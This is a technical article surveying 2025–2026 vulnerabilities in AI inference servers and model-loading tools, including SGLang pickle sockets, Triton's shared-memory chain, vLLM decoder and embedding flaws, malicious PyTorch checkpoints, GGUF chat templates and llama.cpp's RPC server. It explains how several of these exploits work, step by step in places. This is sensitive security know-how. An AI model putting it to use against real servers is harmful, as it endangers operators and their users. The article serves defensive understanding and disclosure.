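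SGLang's developers had tried to prevent flaws like CVE-2026-15969 by writing a loader called SafeUnpickler, which checked each function named in a pickle against a list of dangerous ones and refused any that matched. Dayal found a way past the list. OSV's *CVE-2026-15969* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 9.8, the same as flaws in SGLang code that used pickle with no safeguard.

A blocklist works only if its author thinks of every function that could do harm. Blocking Python's standard function for running system commands is easy, but many other functions run commands as part of their work, load code from a file, or fetch another function by name. A pickle can also call functions from any package installed on the machine. SGLang 0.5.23 directly requires more than 70 packages, and many of those require others. An update to any of them could add a dangerous function that SGLang's blocklist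 doesn't cover.

An allowlist, such as the short list of permitted names in Python's documentation, is safer when developers leave something out. If they omit a function that the server needs, a legitimate message fails and somebody notices, whereas a dangerous function missing from a blocklist causes no visible problem until an attacker finds it.

Avoiding executable formats is safer than filtering them, because even a short list of permitted functions can contain a mistake. SGLang's debugging tool, for example, let users write a small Python expression to choose which data to record, and it limited what the expression could use. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026), a copy of the official record, an attacker could start from a permitted text-search function and follow Python's internal links to functions the tool was supposed to block.

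The record for CVE-2026-111391 appeared on 16 October and covers versions 0.5.10 to 0.5.22. It probably describes the same flaw as CVE-2026-15971 from July, because the tool, the required setting and the kind of escape all match. If so, the flaw had been public for 11 weeks when the new record appeared, and was still in the version released that day.

### The maintainers' position and the current release

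The maintainers have not explained their side to CERT/CC, but there are some mitigating facts. Most of the unsafe sockets belonged to optional features. In March, Orca counted more than 20 places in SGLang's code that used pickle, maintained by different people, and described replacing them all as a significant engineering effort. Changing the format is also disruptive because processes that exchange messages have to switch together. Restricting a socket to 127.0.0.1 is simple, but it does not work for features that connect several machines.

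Twenty-four days after CERT/CC published the first three flaws, SGLang's maintainers released version 0.5.10. CERT/CC also lists a public code change, pull request 20904, among its references for those flaws. By July the maintainers had begun moving the internal messages to msgpack, but the SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC setting still kept pickle on by default, and CERT/CC advised operators to turn that setting off.

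This explains why a complete fix took a long time, but not the lack of replies or why developers added another unauthenticated pickle socket after the danger was well known. SGLang's maintainers published a new version about every two weeks during the second half of 2026, so the release process did not delay the fixes.

SGLang's current release in early December 2026 is 1.0.0. The *Environment Variables* page in that version's documentation lists 0.0.0.0 (every network interface) as the default host address and no default administrator key. The page describes hundreds of settings but not SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC, so an operator would have to check the source code to find out whether version 1.0.0 still uses pickle by default.

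### The same mistake in LMCache

In October 2026 the pattern appeared in LMCache, another widely used component, which stores an inference server's KV cache. LMCache can run inside a vLLM process or as a separate server that several processes share over ZeroMQ. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that the separate server accepted messages without a login and unpacked one type of message with pickle while still reading it, before checking its type.

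The security company JFrog found the flaw, CVE-2026-105192, and gave it a severity score of 9.8 for servers that other machines can reach. It affects every version from 0.3.9, released in October 2025, to 0.5.5. When JFrog disclosed the flaw on 7 October 2026, 0.5.5 was the latest stable version and there was no fixed version.

LMCache's default was safer than SGLang's because the server listened only on 127.0.0.1. But an operator who wants several machines to share a cache has to change that setting, and the project's own Kubernetes example made the server listen on every network interface. JFrog also found that the official container images run LMCache as root, so an attacker who exploited a server set up this way could gain full control inside the container.

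JFrog advised operators to keep the port on the local machine or a trusted cluster network. A firewall limits which machines can attack, but any machine it lets through can still run code on the server.

### The breach at NEAR AI

When Orca published its findings in March, nobody had reported attacks using those SGLang flaws. On 8 November 2026, an attacker broke into NEAR AI through SGLang. NEAR AI sells access to AI models and promises customers that even it cannot read their requests.

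NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), published the next day, says the attacker exploited a remote code execution flaw in SGLang on one inference server. From there the attacker reached other parts of the company's infrastructure, including an internal system behind Private Chat, a product NEAR AI had already retired. The attacker downloaded the names and email addresses of about 100 users, along with plan and balance information for some of them. NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker had opened stored Private Chat conversations or uploaded files.

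The attacker also got into 18 AI agents on an older system and took their chat histories, settings and logs. Two customers' access keys had appeared in logs, and NEAR AI revoked them.

On the day of the attack, the intruder could also have watched customers' requests as the server processed them, including those sent in confidential mode. That mode uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of the hardware whose memory the machine's owner and operating system cannot read. A TEE can also produce a signed statement that lets customers check which software it is running.

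The TEE did not help because SGLang was running inside it. A model cannot answer an encrypted question, so the TEE has to decrypt each request before SGLang can process it. Once the attacker was running code inside the same environment, that code could read the requests as well. The signed statement would not have warned anyone, since it shows only that the server started the expected software, and the expected software contained the flaw. (The 18 agents were not in a TEE at all.)

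NEAR AI revoked all active sessions and administrator credentials, installed a fix on its inference servers and reported the flaw to the SGLang project, which suggests it thought the maintainers might not know about it. The company did not identify the flaw publicly. The Hacker News noted in *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) that NEAR AI gave no CVE number or affected versions and did not say whether the project had released a fix. The attacker may have used a pickle socket, but SGLang had other kinds of flaws in 2026, including the one in the debugging tool and CVE-2026-5760, which lets a malicious model file run code. Other companies running SGLang therefore could not tell from NEAR AI's account whether their own servers were vulnerable.

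The number of people affected is also uncertain. The browser maker Brave had said in October that its assistant, Leo, ran some chats in a TEE operated by NEAR AI, and NEAR AI has not said whether the compromised server handled any of them. NEAR AI told users who had not heard from it that they did not need to do anything, but it did not say whether it had contacted the people whose requests passed through the server that day.

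## Triton, TorchServe and vLLM: attacks through the request interface

An operator can firewall the sockets an inference server uses internally, but customers must be able to reach the request interface. A flaw in that interface endangers even an operator who has closed every other port.

### How an error message opened Triton's private memory

NVIDIA's Triton can serve models from many frameworks because it passes each request to a backend, a component that runs one kind of model. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes how researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, attacked the Python backend. They chose it because it is popular and several other backends depend on it, so a server may be running it even if the operator set up a different kind of model.

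Triton's Python backend has two processes: a C++ process that handles the request, and another that loads the model and runs its code. They exchange data through shared memory, a region that both can read and write directly, which is faster than sending copies. A program opens such a region by name. The backend gives its region a long random name, and the design was safe only as long as no outsider learned that name.

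Triton also offers shared memory to its clients. A program can put a large image in a region of its own and send Triton only the region's name. Triton then reads the image from there, and it can write the model's answer to shared memory too. The attack turns this feature against the backend:

1. The attacker sends an oversized request. The backend fails to enlarge its private region and returns an error message that includes the region's full name.
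2. The attacker registers that name through the client feature. Triton accepts it without checking whether the region belongs to a client.
3. The attacker sends ordinary inference requests that take their input from the private region or put their output there. This lets the attacker read and change the backend's own data.
4. Some of that data consists of pointers, the memory addresses that the backend follows to find other data. A changed pointer can make it read or write outside the region. The attacker can also forge messages between the two processes.

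Wiz withheld the details of how the last step leads to running code, so readers can't fully verify the takeover, but a separate discovery makes it more believable. Ho Xuan Ninh and Tri Dang of Sea Security found that a forged message between Triton's processes could cause an out-of-bounds write. They were working on an entry for Pwn2Own, a hacking contest that had just added an AI category. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) reports that an attacker could combine this flaw with others to run code as root, the most powerful account on the machine.

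None of the three CVEs in Wiz's chain has a critical score. Tenable's *CVE-2025-23320* (2025) scores the name leak at 7.5, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025) scores an out-of-bounds write in the Python backend at 8.1. Kovacs's *Nvidia Triton Vulnerabilities Pose Big Risk to AI Models* reports a medium rating for CVE-2025-23334, which can reveal further information.

The scores understate the danger because CVSS rates each flaw separately. CVSS gives a network attack that needs no login and has total impact a 9.8 if it is easy and an 8.1 if its complexity is high. Writing to the backend's memory is presumably hard for an attacker who has to guess a long random name. The leak reveals that name, so the two flaws together are much closer to a 9.8. Operators who patched only critical flaws would still have been protected, because the update that fixed the chain also fixed two flaws scoring 9.8.

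Wiz reported the chain on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA fixed it on 4 August in version 25.07. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) for September describes another way to find and access the Python backend's shared memory, which an attacker could use to crash the server. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* also lists a new remote code execution flaw in the same backend. Version 25.08 fixed both.

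### Half a million chunks

*Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)*, from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a training exercise on Triton, chosen because it was one of the main targets in Pwn2Own's AI category. An automated code scanner flagged several places where Triton reserved space on the stack, a small area of memory for a function's temporary data. The amount reserved depended on how many pieces the incoming request was in.

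A typical request arrives in one piece, but HTTP lets a client split a request into any number of chunks. Each chunk took six bytes to send and made Triton reserve 16 bytes on the stack. Half a million chunks, about 3 MB in total, used up roughly 8 MB of stack and crashed the server. Ordinary inference requests could trigger the crash, and Triton does not require a login by default.

The two flaws, CVE-2025-23310 and CVE-2025-23311, each scored 9.8, higher than any flaw in Wiz's chain. The researcher tried to turn the crash into code execution and failed. Someone else might succeed, but based on public research so far, Wiz's chain is more dangerous despite its lower scores.

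NVIDIA's fix moved the data to the heap, a much larger pool of memory, and made Triton return an error if that memory runs out. NVIDIA also added tests to catch the same mistake in future code. At least one of the flaws had been in Triton for more than five years.

Attackers do not seem to have exploited Triton's flaws much so far. *nvidia Triton Inference Server Vulnerabilities*, an online tally, lists 49 Triton CVEs since 2024, none of which are in the KEV catalog.

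### TorchServe and ShellTorch

In October 2023, Oligo Security published a group of flaws in TorchServe, PyTorch's own inference server, under the name ShellTorch. In many installations, TorchServe's management interface, which is used to add and remove models, was open to the network without a login. Anyone who could reach it could make the server download a model from any web address (CVE-2023-43654). TorchServe's model packages can include Python code, so an attacker could use a malicious model to take over the server.

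TorchServe's maintainers have since stopped developing it and plan no more security patches, so anyone still running it will have to deal with new flaws themselves.

### Images, video and embeddings in vLLM

Besides text, vLLM accepts images, audio, video and numerical inputs called embeddings. These need more decoding than text, and vLLM passes many of them to third-party libraries written in C or C++. A memory error in one of those libraries can therefore be exposed to attackers through vLLM's public interface.

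CVE-2026-22778, which scores 9.8, is the clearest example. On a server with a video model, a user can send a link to a video. vLLM downloads it and passes it to OpenCV, an image-processing library that bundles the video decoder FFmpeg. Video files often store color at a quarter of the resolution of brightness. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026), a malicious video could make the decoder write brightness data into the space reserved for color. Only a quarter of the data fit there, and the rest overwrote whatever came next in memory.

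To run code this way, an attacker needs to know where things are in memory, and operating systems randomize those addresses to make that hard. As with Triton, an error message leaked useful information. When vLLM received a broken image, it sent back Python's error text, including a memory address. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail* estimates that this cut the number of guesses from four billion to about eight.

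An access key did not stop the attack, which also worked through /invocations, an endpoint the key does not protect. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) adds that servers without a video model were unaffected and that version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) listed no known exploitation in early February 2026.

The fix included a function that strips memory addresses from error messages, but the developers did not apply it everywhere. NVD's *CVE-2026-54236 Detail*, published in June, describes several routes that still sent addresses to users, including the one that imitates Anthropic's interface. A leaked address would make the next memory error in a decoder much easier to exploit, though it doesn't let anyone run code on its own.

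A different vulnerability in vLLM involved embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts text before processing it. One vLLM option lets clients send embeddings directly, as saved PyTorch data. PyTorch can save a mostly empty array in "sparse" form, which lists only the nonzero values and their positions. Since version 2.8.0, PyTorch has not checked these positions by default. If a client sends an array with ten places and the entry "7 at position 50", vLLM writes the 7 to memory outside the array when it expands the data.

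GitLab's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) scores this flaw 8.8 and warns that it could crash the server and possibly let an attacker run code. A loader that refused every function call would not have prevented this, because the harmful part of the file is just a number.

Fixing the vulnerability took several attempts. Version 0.11.1, in November 2025, only turned the option off by default. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026), this left the cause in place, and the code for multimodal embeddings lacked the check until version 0.13.0. Later versions turned on PyTorch's own check while loading the data, but that setting applies to the whole process. If a request contained two embeddings, vLLM loaded them at the same time, and the first to finish could turn the check off while the other was still loading. NVD's *CVE-2026-73557 Detail* (2026) records the fix in version 0.26.0, nine months after the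 original advisory.

### Requests that use up memory

Many attacks on vLLM use a small request to make the server run out of memory, which requires no memory-safety bug. A plain white image of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels can be under 10 MB as a file but takes up 7.5 GB once unpacked at three bytes per pixel. Pillow, the Python library that opens images, limits image size to guard against this.

That limit is also a single setting for the whole process, and vLLM's code for the Nemotron-VL models changed it on loading. Ferris (2026), in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*, reports that an attacker without a login could then exhaust the server's memory. The flaw, CVE-2026-116177, scores 7.5 and affects versions 0.10.2 to 0.24. Ferris wrote on 26 October that vLLM had released the patch that week, but 0.25.0 must have come out earlier, because in mid-August NVD already listed 0.26.0 as the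 fix for another flaw. Operators who update regularly therefore had the patch well before the warning.

Audio can expand in the same way. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54233* (2026) describes a 25 MB recording, submitted for transcription, that unpacked to about 14.9 GB. vLLM added a limit on the length of decoded audio, but only for transcription. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package*, the chat interface called the same decoder without a limit, so a file of a few kilobytes could still expand to several gigabytes. The same list describes an attack on servers running certain Qwen video models, in which 74 extra bytes of settings increased memory use sixfold, to more than 13 GB.

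An attacker who crashes an inference server interrupts everyone who is using it, and a large model can take minutes to reload. A more serious flaw on GitLab's list is an arithmetic overflow in vLLM's GPU code. vLLM processes several users' requests together in a batch to use the GPU efficiently, and the overflow could give the last user in a batch part or all of the first user's answer. The security company X41 found another flaw on the list when it audited the source code. That flaw let people use vLLM's interface without the access key that the operator had set.

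### LMDeploy and the twelve-hour attack

LMDeploy, an inference toolkit from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, downloaded images from any address a user supplied, including addresses inside the operator's private network. This server-side request forgery flaw is CVE-2026-33626, with a severity score of 7.5 (The Hacker News, 2026). The most tempting target is the metadata service that cloud providers run for each rented machine. It can give temporary credentials for the customer's cloud account to any program on the machine that requests them.

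LMDeploy's maintainers published the advisory on the project's own page on 18 April 2026, and it appeared in GitHub's main database on 21 April. The security company Sysdig set up a honeypot with a vulnerable copy of LMDeploy soon after the database entry. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports that the first attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes after that entry, though the attacker may have had three and a half days to prepare, counting from the first publication.

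The attacker sent ten requests in eight minutes. One tried to get credentials from the metadata service. Others used the image loader to check which programs were running on the machine by trying the usual ports of the databases Redis and MySQL. Another made the server contact an outside address, which would confirm that the flaw could be exploited. The attacker also called an administrative function that disconnects machines in an LMDeploy cluster. By default, this function required no login.

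Nobody had published exploit code at the time. Sysdig argues that the advisory was detailed enough for a language model to write an exploit from it. That's plausible, but this attack hardly required a model's help, since it is an ordinary request with an internal address in place of the image's address. The episode is good evidence of how quickly attackers react, but because the target was a decoy, it doesn't show how many real servers they broke into.

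Version 0.12.3 of LMDeploy checks each address and refuses local and private ones. Two flaws in vLLM suggest that such checks are hard to get right. Its maintainers restricted image addresses in 2025, but the code that checked an address and the code that fetched it interpreted backslashes differently, so an attacker could get a forbidden address past the check. After they fixed that, another researcher found that the code for one model family, MiMo, fetched images and audio without the check.

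On 26 November 2026, OffSeq's *InternLM LMDeploy 0.9.0 through 0.18.0 contains an unbounded resource allocation vulnerability* (2026) described a flaw in LMDeploy's administrative functions, the same group that the attacker had probed in April. Anyone who can reach the affected function can exhaust the server's memory without logging in.

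## PyTorch and chat templates: model files that run code when loaded

An attacker who cannot reach a server may still get its owner to download a model. Hugging Face, the main public hub, hosts more than three million models and lets anyone upload one, according to a presentation on the events site of Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux. The slides also mention a fake OpenAI model that had 244,000 downloads before its removal. (That counts downloads, many of them perhaps automated, and not infected machines.)

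### How torch.load rebuilds a model

PyTorch saves a model with torch.save and loads it with torch.load. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* describes the usual file as a ZIP archive. Inside it, plain binary files called storages hold the weights, and a pickle file named data.pkl holds the instructions for rebuilding them into named arrays. For a very small model, part of these instructions might amount to "call the function that rebuilds arrays on storage 0, with 2 rows and 4 columns, and name the result l0.weight".

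PyTorch keeps the recipe separate from the numbers because several arrays can share one storage. If a programmer saves the first five values of a 999-number array, the file contains all 999, and the recipe records which five belong to the saved array. This separation also lets a malicious file contain a recipe that doesn't match its numbers.

Loading even a harmless file requires PyTorch to call functions, so the developers could not forbid calls altogether. Instead, they added a setting, weights_only, that replaces Python's pickle reader with a stricter one. The stricter reader cannot import anything and calls only functions on an allowlist. PyTorch's built-in list includes the functions that rebuild arrays and a few simple containers, such as ordered dictionaries, and programmers can add others. With the setting off, torch.load calls any function the file specifies.

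### CVE-2025-32434: a second file format

The allowlist design was sound, but torch.load also accepted files that bypassed the strict reader. Ji'an Zhou and Li'shuo Song, security engineers at Alibaba Cloud, noticed that torch.load still opened TorchScript files when weights_only was on. They presented this finding at the DEF CON hacking conference in *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* (2025). TorchScript is a PyTorch format that stores a model's computations along with its weights. According to Palo Alto Networks, its contents include Python source files.

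TorchScript runs those computations in its own engine. *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch*, Conference Intel's summary of another talk by the pair, reports that the engine has more than 2,000 built-in operations, and that two of them could write and read files of an attacker's choosing. An attacker who can write files can often get code to run, for instance by replacing a script that the machine will run later.

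The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.3, and OpenCVE (2025) does not list it in the KEV catalog. It mattered mainly because careful people were relying on the setting. GitHub's *PyTorch* (2025) notes that PyTorch's documentation called it safe. vLLM's maintainers had already patched one malicious-model flaw by turning the setting on. GitLab's *CVE-2025-24357 Malicious model remote code execution fix bypass with PyTorch < 2.6.0* (2025) explains that this patch did not work with older versions of PyTorch, so an operator could have installed it and still been vulnerable.

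PyTorch 2.6.0 fixed the flaw by refusing TorchScript files when the setting is on. Users of projects that required a specific older version of PyTorch remained exposed.

### The new default in PyTorch 2.6

The same release turned weights_only on by default. The PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki announced this in *BC-Breaking Change* in November 2024 and cited a recent attack as an example of the danger. An intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had disrupted the training of large models, partly by hiding code in their checkpoints, the copies of a model that engineers save during training.

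The new default blocks the ordinary pickle attack without any action by the user. It also broke working programs, because some older files contain a whole Python object instead of a plain dictionary of weights. When such a file fails to load, the first remedy in the error message is to turn weights_only off, which "will likely succeed" but could run malicious code. The message includes a warning to do this only with files from a trusted source. PyTorch's documentation also recommends turning the setting off for old files that contain whole models. A user in a hurry will probably do so without checking where the file came from.

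The default also has no effect on programs that turn the setting off. An operator who can't edit such a program can override that choice by setting TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD to 1.

### Memory errors in the restricted loader

Zhou later found CVE-2026-24747 in the strict reader itself. GitHub's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) scores it 8.8 and describes two missing checks. The reader did not verify that an object was a dictionary before storing an entry in it, and it did not compare the size of a storage in the recipe with the amount of data in the archive. If the recipe specified a million numbers and the archive contained ten, PyTorch could create an array that extended far beyond its own memory. A malicious file could exploit either omission without using a forbidden function. Version 2.10.0 added the checks. CISA had recorded no exploitation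 by 30 January 2026, according to MITRE, but Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still lists the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases as vulnerable.

Inga Cherny of the security company Cato Networks had reported a size mismatch of this kind on 23 December 2025. In *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise*, Cherny (2026) writes that PyTorch closed her report as out of scope on 29 January. This was odd, since GitHub had published the advisory for what looks like the same flaw two days earlier. Cherny also warns that organizations that follow every best practice are still vulnerable, but if the two flaws are the same, that is no longer true of anyone running PyTorch 2.10.0 or later.

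PyTorch's developers may have considered such problems a known limitation. In October 2025, PyTorch added a warning to its documentation that the weights_only setting does not prevent crashes and might not prevent memory corruption. The warning also covers arrays that load without trouble but cause an out-of-bounds write when a program later uses them, as happened with the embeddings sent to vLLM. However, rule B614 in Bandit, a program that checks Python code for security mistakes, still recommends weights_only as a "safe" alternative.

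### LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift: from a web form to torch.load

LLaMA-Factory's CVE-2025-53002 shows how an attacker could reach torch.load without touching the victim's files. LLaMA-Factory has a web page on which users set up a training job, and one of its fields takes the path of an adapter, which can be the name of a repository on Hugging Face. The advisory, which Fluid Attacks reproduces, traces what happened to that text:

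1. The web page passed the path to the training process.
2. The training process looked in the repository for a file called value_head.bin, which contains a small extra part of the model, and downloaded it.
3. LLaMA-Factory opened the file with torch.load and did not set weights_only.
4. If the file was a malicious pickle, its code ran on the training machine.

The attacker needed a free Hugging Face account and either access to the web page or a user willing to enter the name of the attacker's repository. The interface would not have alerted the victim. NVD's *CVE-2025-53002 Detail* lists versions up to 0.9.3 as affected. GitLab's *LLaMA-Factory allows Code Injection through improper vhead_file safeguards* (2025) identifies the missing setting as the root cause. Because LLaMA-Factory left the choice to PyTorch, the new default should have stopped the attack on machines with PyTorch 2.6 or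 later.

In ms-swift, the same kind of web form reaches torch.load through a system command. The program inserts the adapter path into a text command, "swift" followed by the user's settings, and has the operating system run it. This starts a separate process, which loads the adapter without the safety check. A code scanner that follows function calls from the form to torch.load can miss this connection because the system command is just text.

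Dong and colleagues found this variant with InfraScope, a set of language-model agents that take a published flaw and look for the same behavior in other projects, even where the code is different. In a test on 20 projects, starting from eight published flaws, InfraScope reported 31 candidates, of which 24 were real. The researchers also counted nine publicly disclosed deserialization flaws in model loading across five projects. These can't all come from copied code. Any team that builds a tool for adapting other people's models has to load files from strangers, and for years torch.load was unsafe unless the programmer changed a setting.

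### NeMo: Python files beside the weights

A model's repository can also include Python files, for example when standard libraries don't support the model's design. Hugging Face's software runs these files only if the user turns on an option called trust_remote_code. NVIDIA's NeMo, a framework for building and adapting language models, always turned this option on in several of its importers, so importing a model with them ran any code that came with it. Cherny reported this in September 2025, and NVIDIA disclosed it in February 2026 as CVE-2025-33236, with a severity score of 7.8.

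An attacker could exploit the flaw with a misleading name, such as Cherny's example "meta-1lama", which replaces the first "l" in "llama" with the digit 1. The format of the weights would not matter, because the malicious code is in a separate file.

PyTorch had a milder version of the problem in torch.hub, its tool for fetching models from code repositories. By default, torch.hub ran code from untrusted repositories after printing only a warning. Since version 2.11, it asks the user to confirm first.

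### Chat templates in GGUF files

GGUF is a format that packs a model's weights and settings into one file. It doesn't use pickle, but one of its settings, the chat template, can contain a small program. A chat model takes a conversation as a single text, with markers that show where each speaker begins. Different models use different markers, so the publisher includes a template that describes how to assemble the text. Most inference servers process the template with Jinja2, a Python library that web developers use to generate pages.

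Jinja2 templates can contain loops and conditions and look up the properties of Python objects. A template can therefore follow Python's internal links to a function that runs system commands, much as in the attack on SGLang's debugging tool. Jinja2 has a sandboxed mode that blocks access to these links, but SGLang used the ordinary mode in its reranking function, which sorts documents by relevance to a query.

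This is CVE-2026-5760, which Stuart Beck discovered and CERT/CC published on 20 April 2026. The attack required an operator to load a GGUF file with a malicious template that included a phrase directing SGLang to the vulnerable code. The attacker's code ran on the server only when someone sent a reranking request, which caused SGLang to process the template. CERT/CC recommended switching to the sandboxed mode but again got no reply from the maintainers. Wiz reports that the project later accepted a fix from a community contributor.

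The Hacker News (2026) gives the flaw a score of 9.8, which seems too high. That score implies that the victim doesn't have to do anything, but here an operator must first load the attacker's model. CVE-2026-24747 in PyTorch has the same requirement and scores 8.8. Researchers had already found the same mistake in 2024 in llama_cpp_python, a package for running GGUF models from Python, and vLLM's maintainers dealt with a related template flaw in late 2025.

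### Who is responsible for a malicious model?

PyTorch's *Security Policy* says that "Pytorch models are programs" and that running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code. It tells users to run such models in an isolated environment and never to load an untrusted file with weights_only off. The policy does not count these dangers as vulnerabilities in PyTorch. A good argument for this is that a format that can restore any Python object has to be able to call functions, and PyTorch cannot determine which calls the user wanted.

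Cherny objects that people don't treat models as programs. Companies check software packages for known flaws and verify their origin, but they download models as if they were harmless data and load them on machines that hold cloud credentials. Both sides agree that a model file can contain code but disagree on whether the user or the software should guard against it.

The policy is fair to an engineer who calls torch.load directly and has read the documentation, but much less fair to someone who types a repository's name into LLaMA-Factory's form or imports a model with NeMo, which overrode a safe default without prompting the user. Isolation is also only a partial defense, because a training job usually needs its data and a cloud storage key, and malicious code inside the sandbox could steal both. PyTorch's developers have in practice moved toward the critics' position by changing the defaults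 of torch.load and torch.hub. This seems right, since most people who download a model want only its weights, and loading those doesn't require running a stranger's code.

### Safetensors and its limits

Hugging Face developed safetensors, a format that cannot express a function call, for this purpose. SecurityBrief reports that the format is now a PyTorch Foundation project. Most models use it, according to the vLLM advisory in Corgea's *vllm*.

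A program that accepts pickle files is still at risk however popular safetensors is, because the attacker chooses which format to upload. vLLM was vulnerable to malicious checkpoints even though most of the models its users loaded were in safetensors. A program gets the full benefit of safetensors only if it refuses the older formats.

PyTorch's policy describes safetensors as the safest option but also the most restricted. The format can't store arbitrary Python objects, which some researchers save with the weights so they can resume an interrupted experiment. Using it also doesn't make the rest of a repository safe, including Python files and chat templates, and doesn't show whether someone trained the model to misbehave. Converting an old pickle file to safetensors can be risky, because it normally means loading the file first. This is safest on an isolated machine with no passwords or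 keys on it.

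## llama.cpp and deep learning libraries: memory errors and the fuzzers that find them

Even a model stored in safetensors needs a program to read it and do the arithmetic. The fastest programs are mostly written in C, C++ and CUDA, NVIDIA's language for GPU code, and most memory errors occur in these languages.

### Why the fast code is prone to memory errors

Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications. Plain Python would be far too slow because it does extra work at every step, including checking the type of each number. PyTorch and TensorFlow therefore pass each operation, or operator, to a compiled function called a kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel). Compiled code is faster partly because it leaves out checks. For example, C++ normally doesn't check that a position is within an array's bounds unless the programmer writes that check.

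The comparison is easy to get wrong on a GPU. A GPU runs many copies of a kernel, called threads, in parallel and starts them in groups of a fixed size. If an array has 1,000 numbers and each group has 256 threads, the GPU has to start four groups, or 1,024 threads. The kernel must check for the last 24 threads and make them do nothing, or they will write past the end of the array. *GPU-Fuzz* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found errors in PyTorch, TensorFlow and Baidu's PaddlePaddle, and wrong group counts and faulty boundary tests were a common cause.

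Mistakes also occur between the Python and C++ layers of an operator. The Python layer usually sets the rules for the operator's arguments, and the C++ layer may assume that the arguments already follow them. *Rise From The Ashes* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of EmbeddingBag, a PyTorch operator that accepts only inputs with one or two dimensions. The C++ code did not check the number of dimensions, so it could continue running with an input of the wrong shape.

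### When a multiplication overflows

Deep learning libraries store numbers in tensors, which are arrays with any number of dimensions. Suppose a program keeps sizes in a single byte, which wraps around to 0 after 255. A model file describes a tensor with 20 rows and 13 columns, at one byte per number. The tensor needs 260 bytes, but the program's multiplication gives 260 − 256 = 4, so it reserves four bytes. It then writes all 20 rows of 13 numbers, and 256 bytes land past the end of the reserved memory.

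Checking the product doesn't help, because four bytes is a plausible size. A safe program divides before multiplying. Since 255 ÷ 13 is 19 with a remainder, it can reject any tensor with 13 columns and more than 19 rows.

Real programs use 64-bit sizes, which wrap around to zero only after about 18 quintillion, but the person who writes the file can choose dimensions large enough to exceed that limit. The Linux company SUSE describes such a flaw in llama.cpp, an open-source C and C++ program that runs language models on anything from a laptop to a server. A malicious GGUF file could make llama.cpp calculate a size of about 4 MB for a tensor that needed exabytes (billions of gigabytes). The file would pass the memory check, and the program would overrun its memory when it processed the tensor. Build b7824 fixed the calculation.

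### Other flaws in llama.cpp's file reader and server

The header of a GGUF file also gives the number of tensors. In 2024, researchers at Talos, Cisco's security research group, found that llama.cpp multiplied this number by 88, the size in bytes of its record for each tensor, without checking for overflow. They also found that llama.cpp had room for four dimensions per tensor but read the number of dimensions from the file, so a file that gave a higher number made it write past the end of the list of dimensions.

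In 2025, the same kind of error turned up in an addition. t1b4n3's *CVE 2025 53630* explains that the file reader added up the sizes of all the tensors without checking whether the total fitted in 64 bits. GCVE's *CVE-2025-53630* records that this could cause reads and writes outside the reserved memory. The maintainers seem to have fixed these calculations one at a time, as people reported them.

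A number in an ordinary request can also cause a memory error. When a conversation becomes too long for a model, llama.cpp's web server can discard some of the earlier text, and a request can set how much. According to Averlon's *CVE-2026-21869*, a negative amount made the server write outside its memory. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity and had no fix when its record appeared.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43632* (2026) describes a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. This one affected only servers that operators had set to sleep when idle. Underhill's *DEF CON 34* (2026) reports that researchers presented ten llama.cpp vulnerabilities at the DEF CON hacking conference in the same month, August 2026.

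### The RPC server and CVE-2026-137567

llama.cpp has an optional component, the RPC (remote procedure call) server, that lets one machine do part of another machine's computation. Rohlf (2025), in *Exploring the Security of the GGML RPC Server*, explains that each message consists of a command, a length and a body, which can describe a tensor and where its data is in the server's memory. The server has no login and no sandbox, so anyone who can connect can send commands.

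On 26 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck disclosed CVE-2026-137567, an out-of-bounds write in this server. According to the official description, reproduced in ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026), an attacker first gets the address of one of the server's memory buffers by requesting it from the server. The attacker then asks the server to copy data into a tensor that has zero elements and an address below the start of the buffer. The server skips its bounds check for the empty tensor but still makes the copy. The amount copied presumably depends on the source tensor, although the developers may have thought a tensor with no data didn't need a check.

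The llama.cpp flaw can cause a crash or remote code execution. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) gives it a severity score of 9.8 and lists builds b11450 to b12657 as affected. The maintainers released the fixed build, b12658, two days before the disclosure. Nobody had reported an attack by the time of the disclosure. People who run llama.cpp on a single machine without the RPC server were not at risk.

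An earlier flaw in the server was very similar. NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail* describes how a zero in a different field, the one that identifies a tensor's buffer, made the server skip all bounds checks. The fix only rejected that zero. In August, Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026) reported that the same function also failed to check the fields that specify what to compute. The project's issue tracker had automatically closed the report because nobody responded to it.

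In July 2025, Rohlf proposed a change that would have made these attacks harder. The server identified its buffers to clients by their real memory addresses, and his change replaced these with random numbers. He warned that many other address leaks remained, and the records of both zero-value flaws still describe attackers obtaining addresses from the server.

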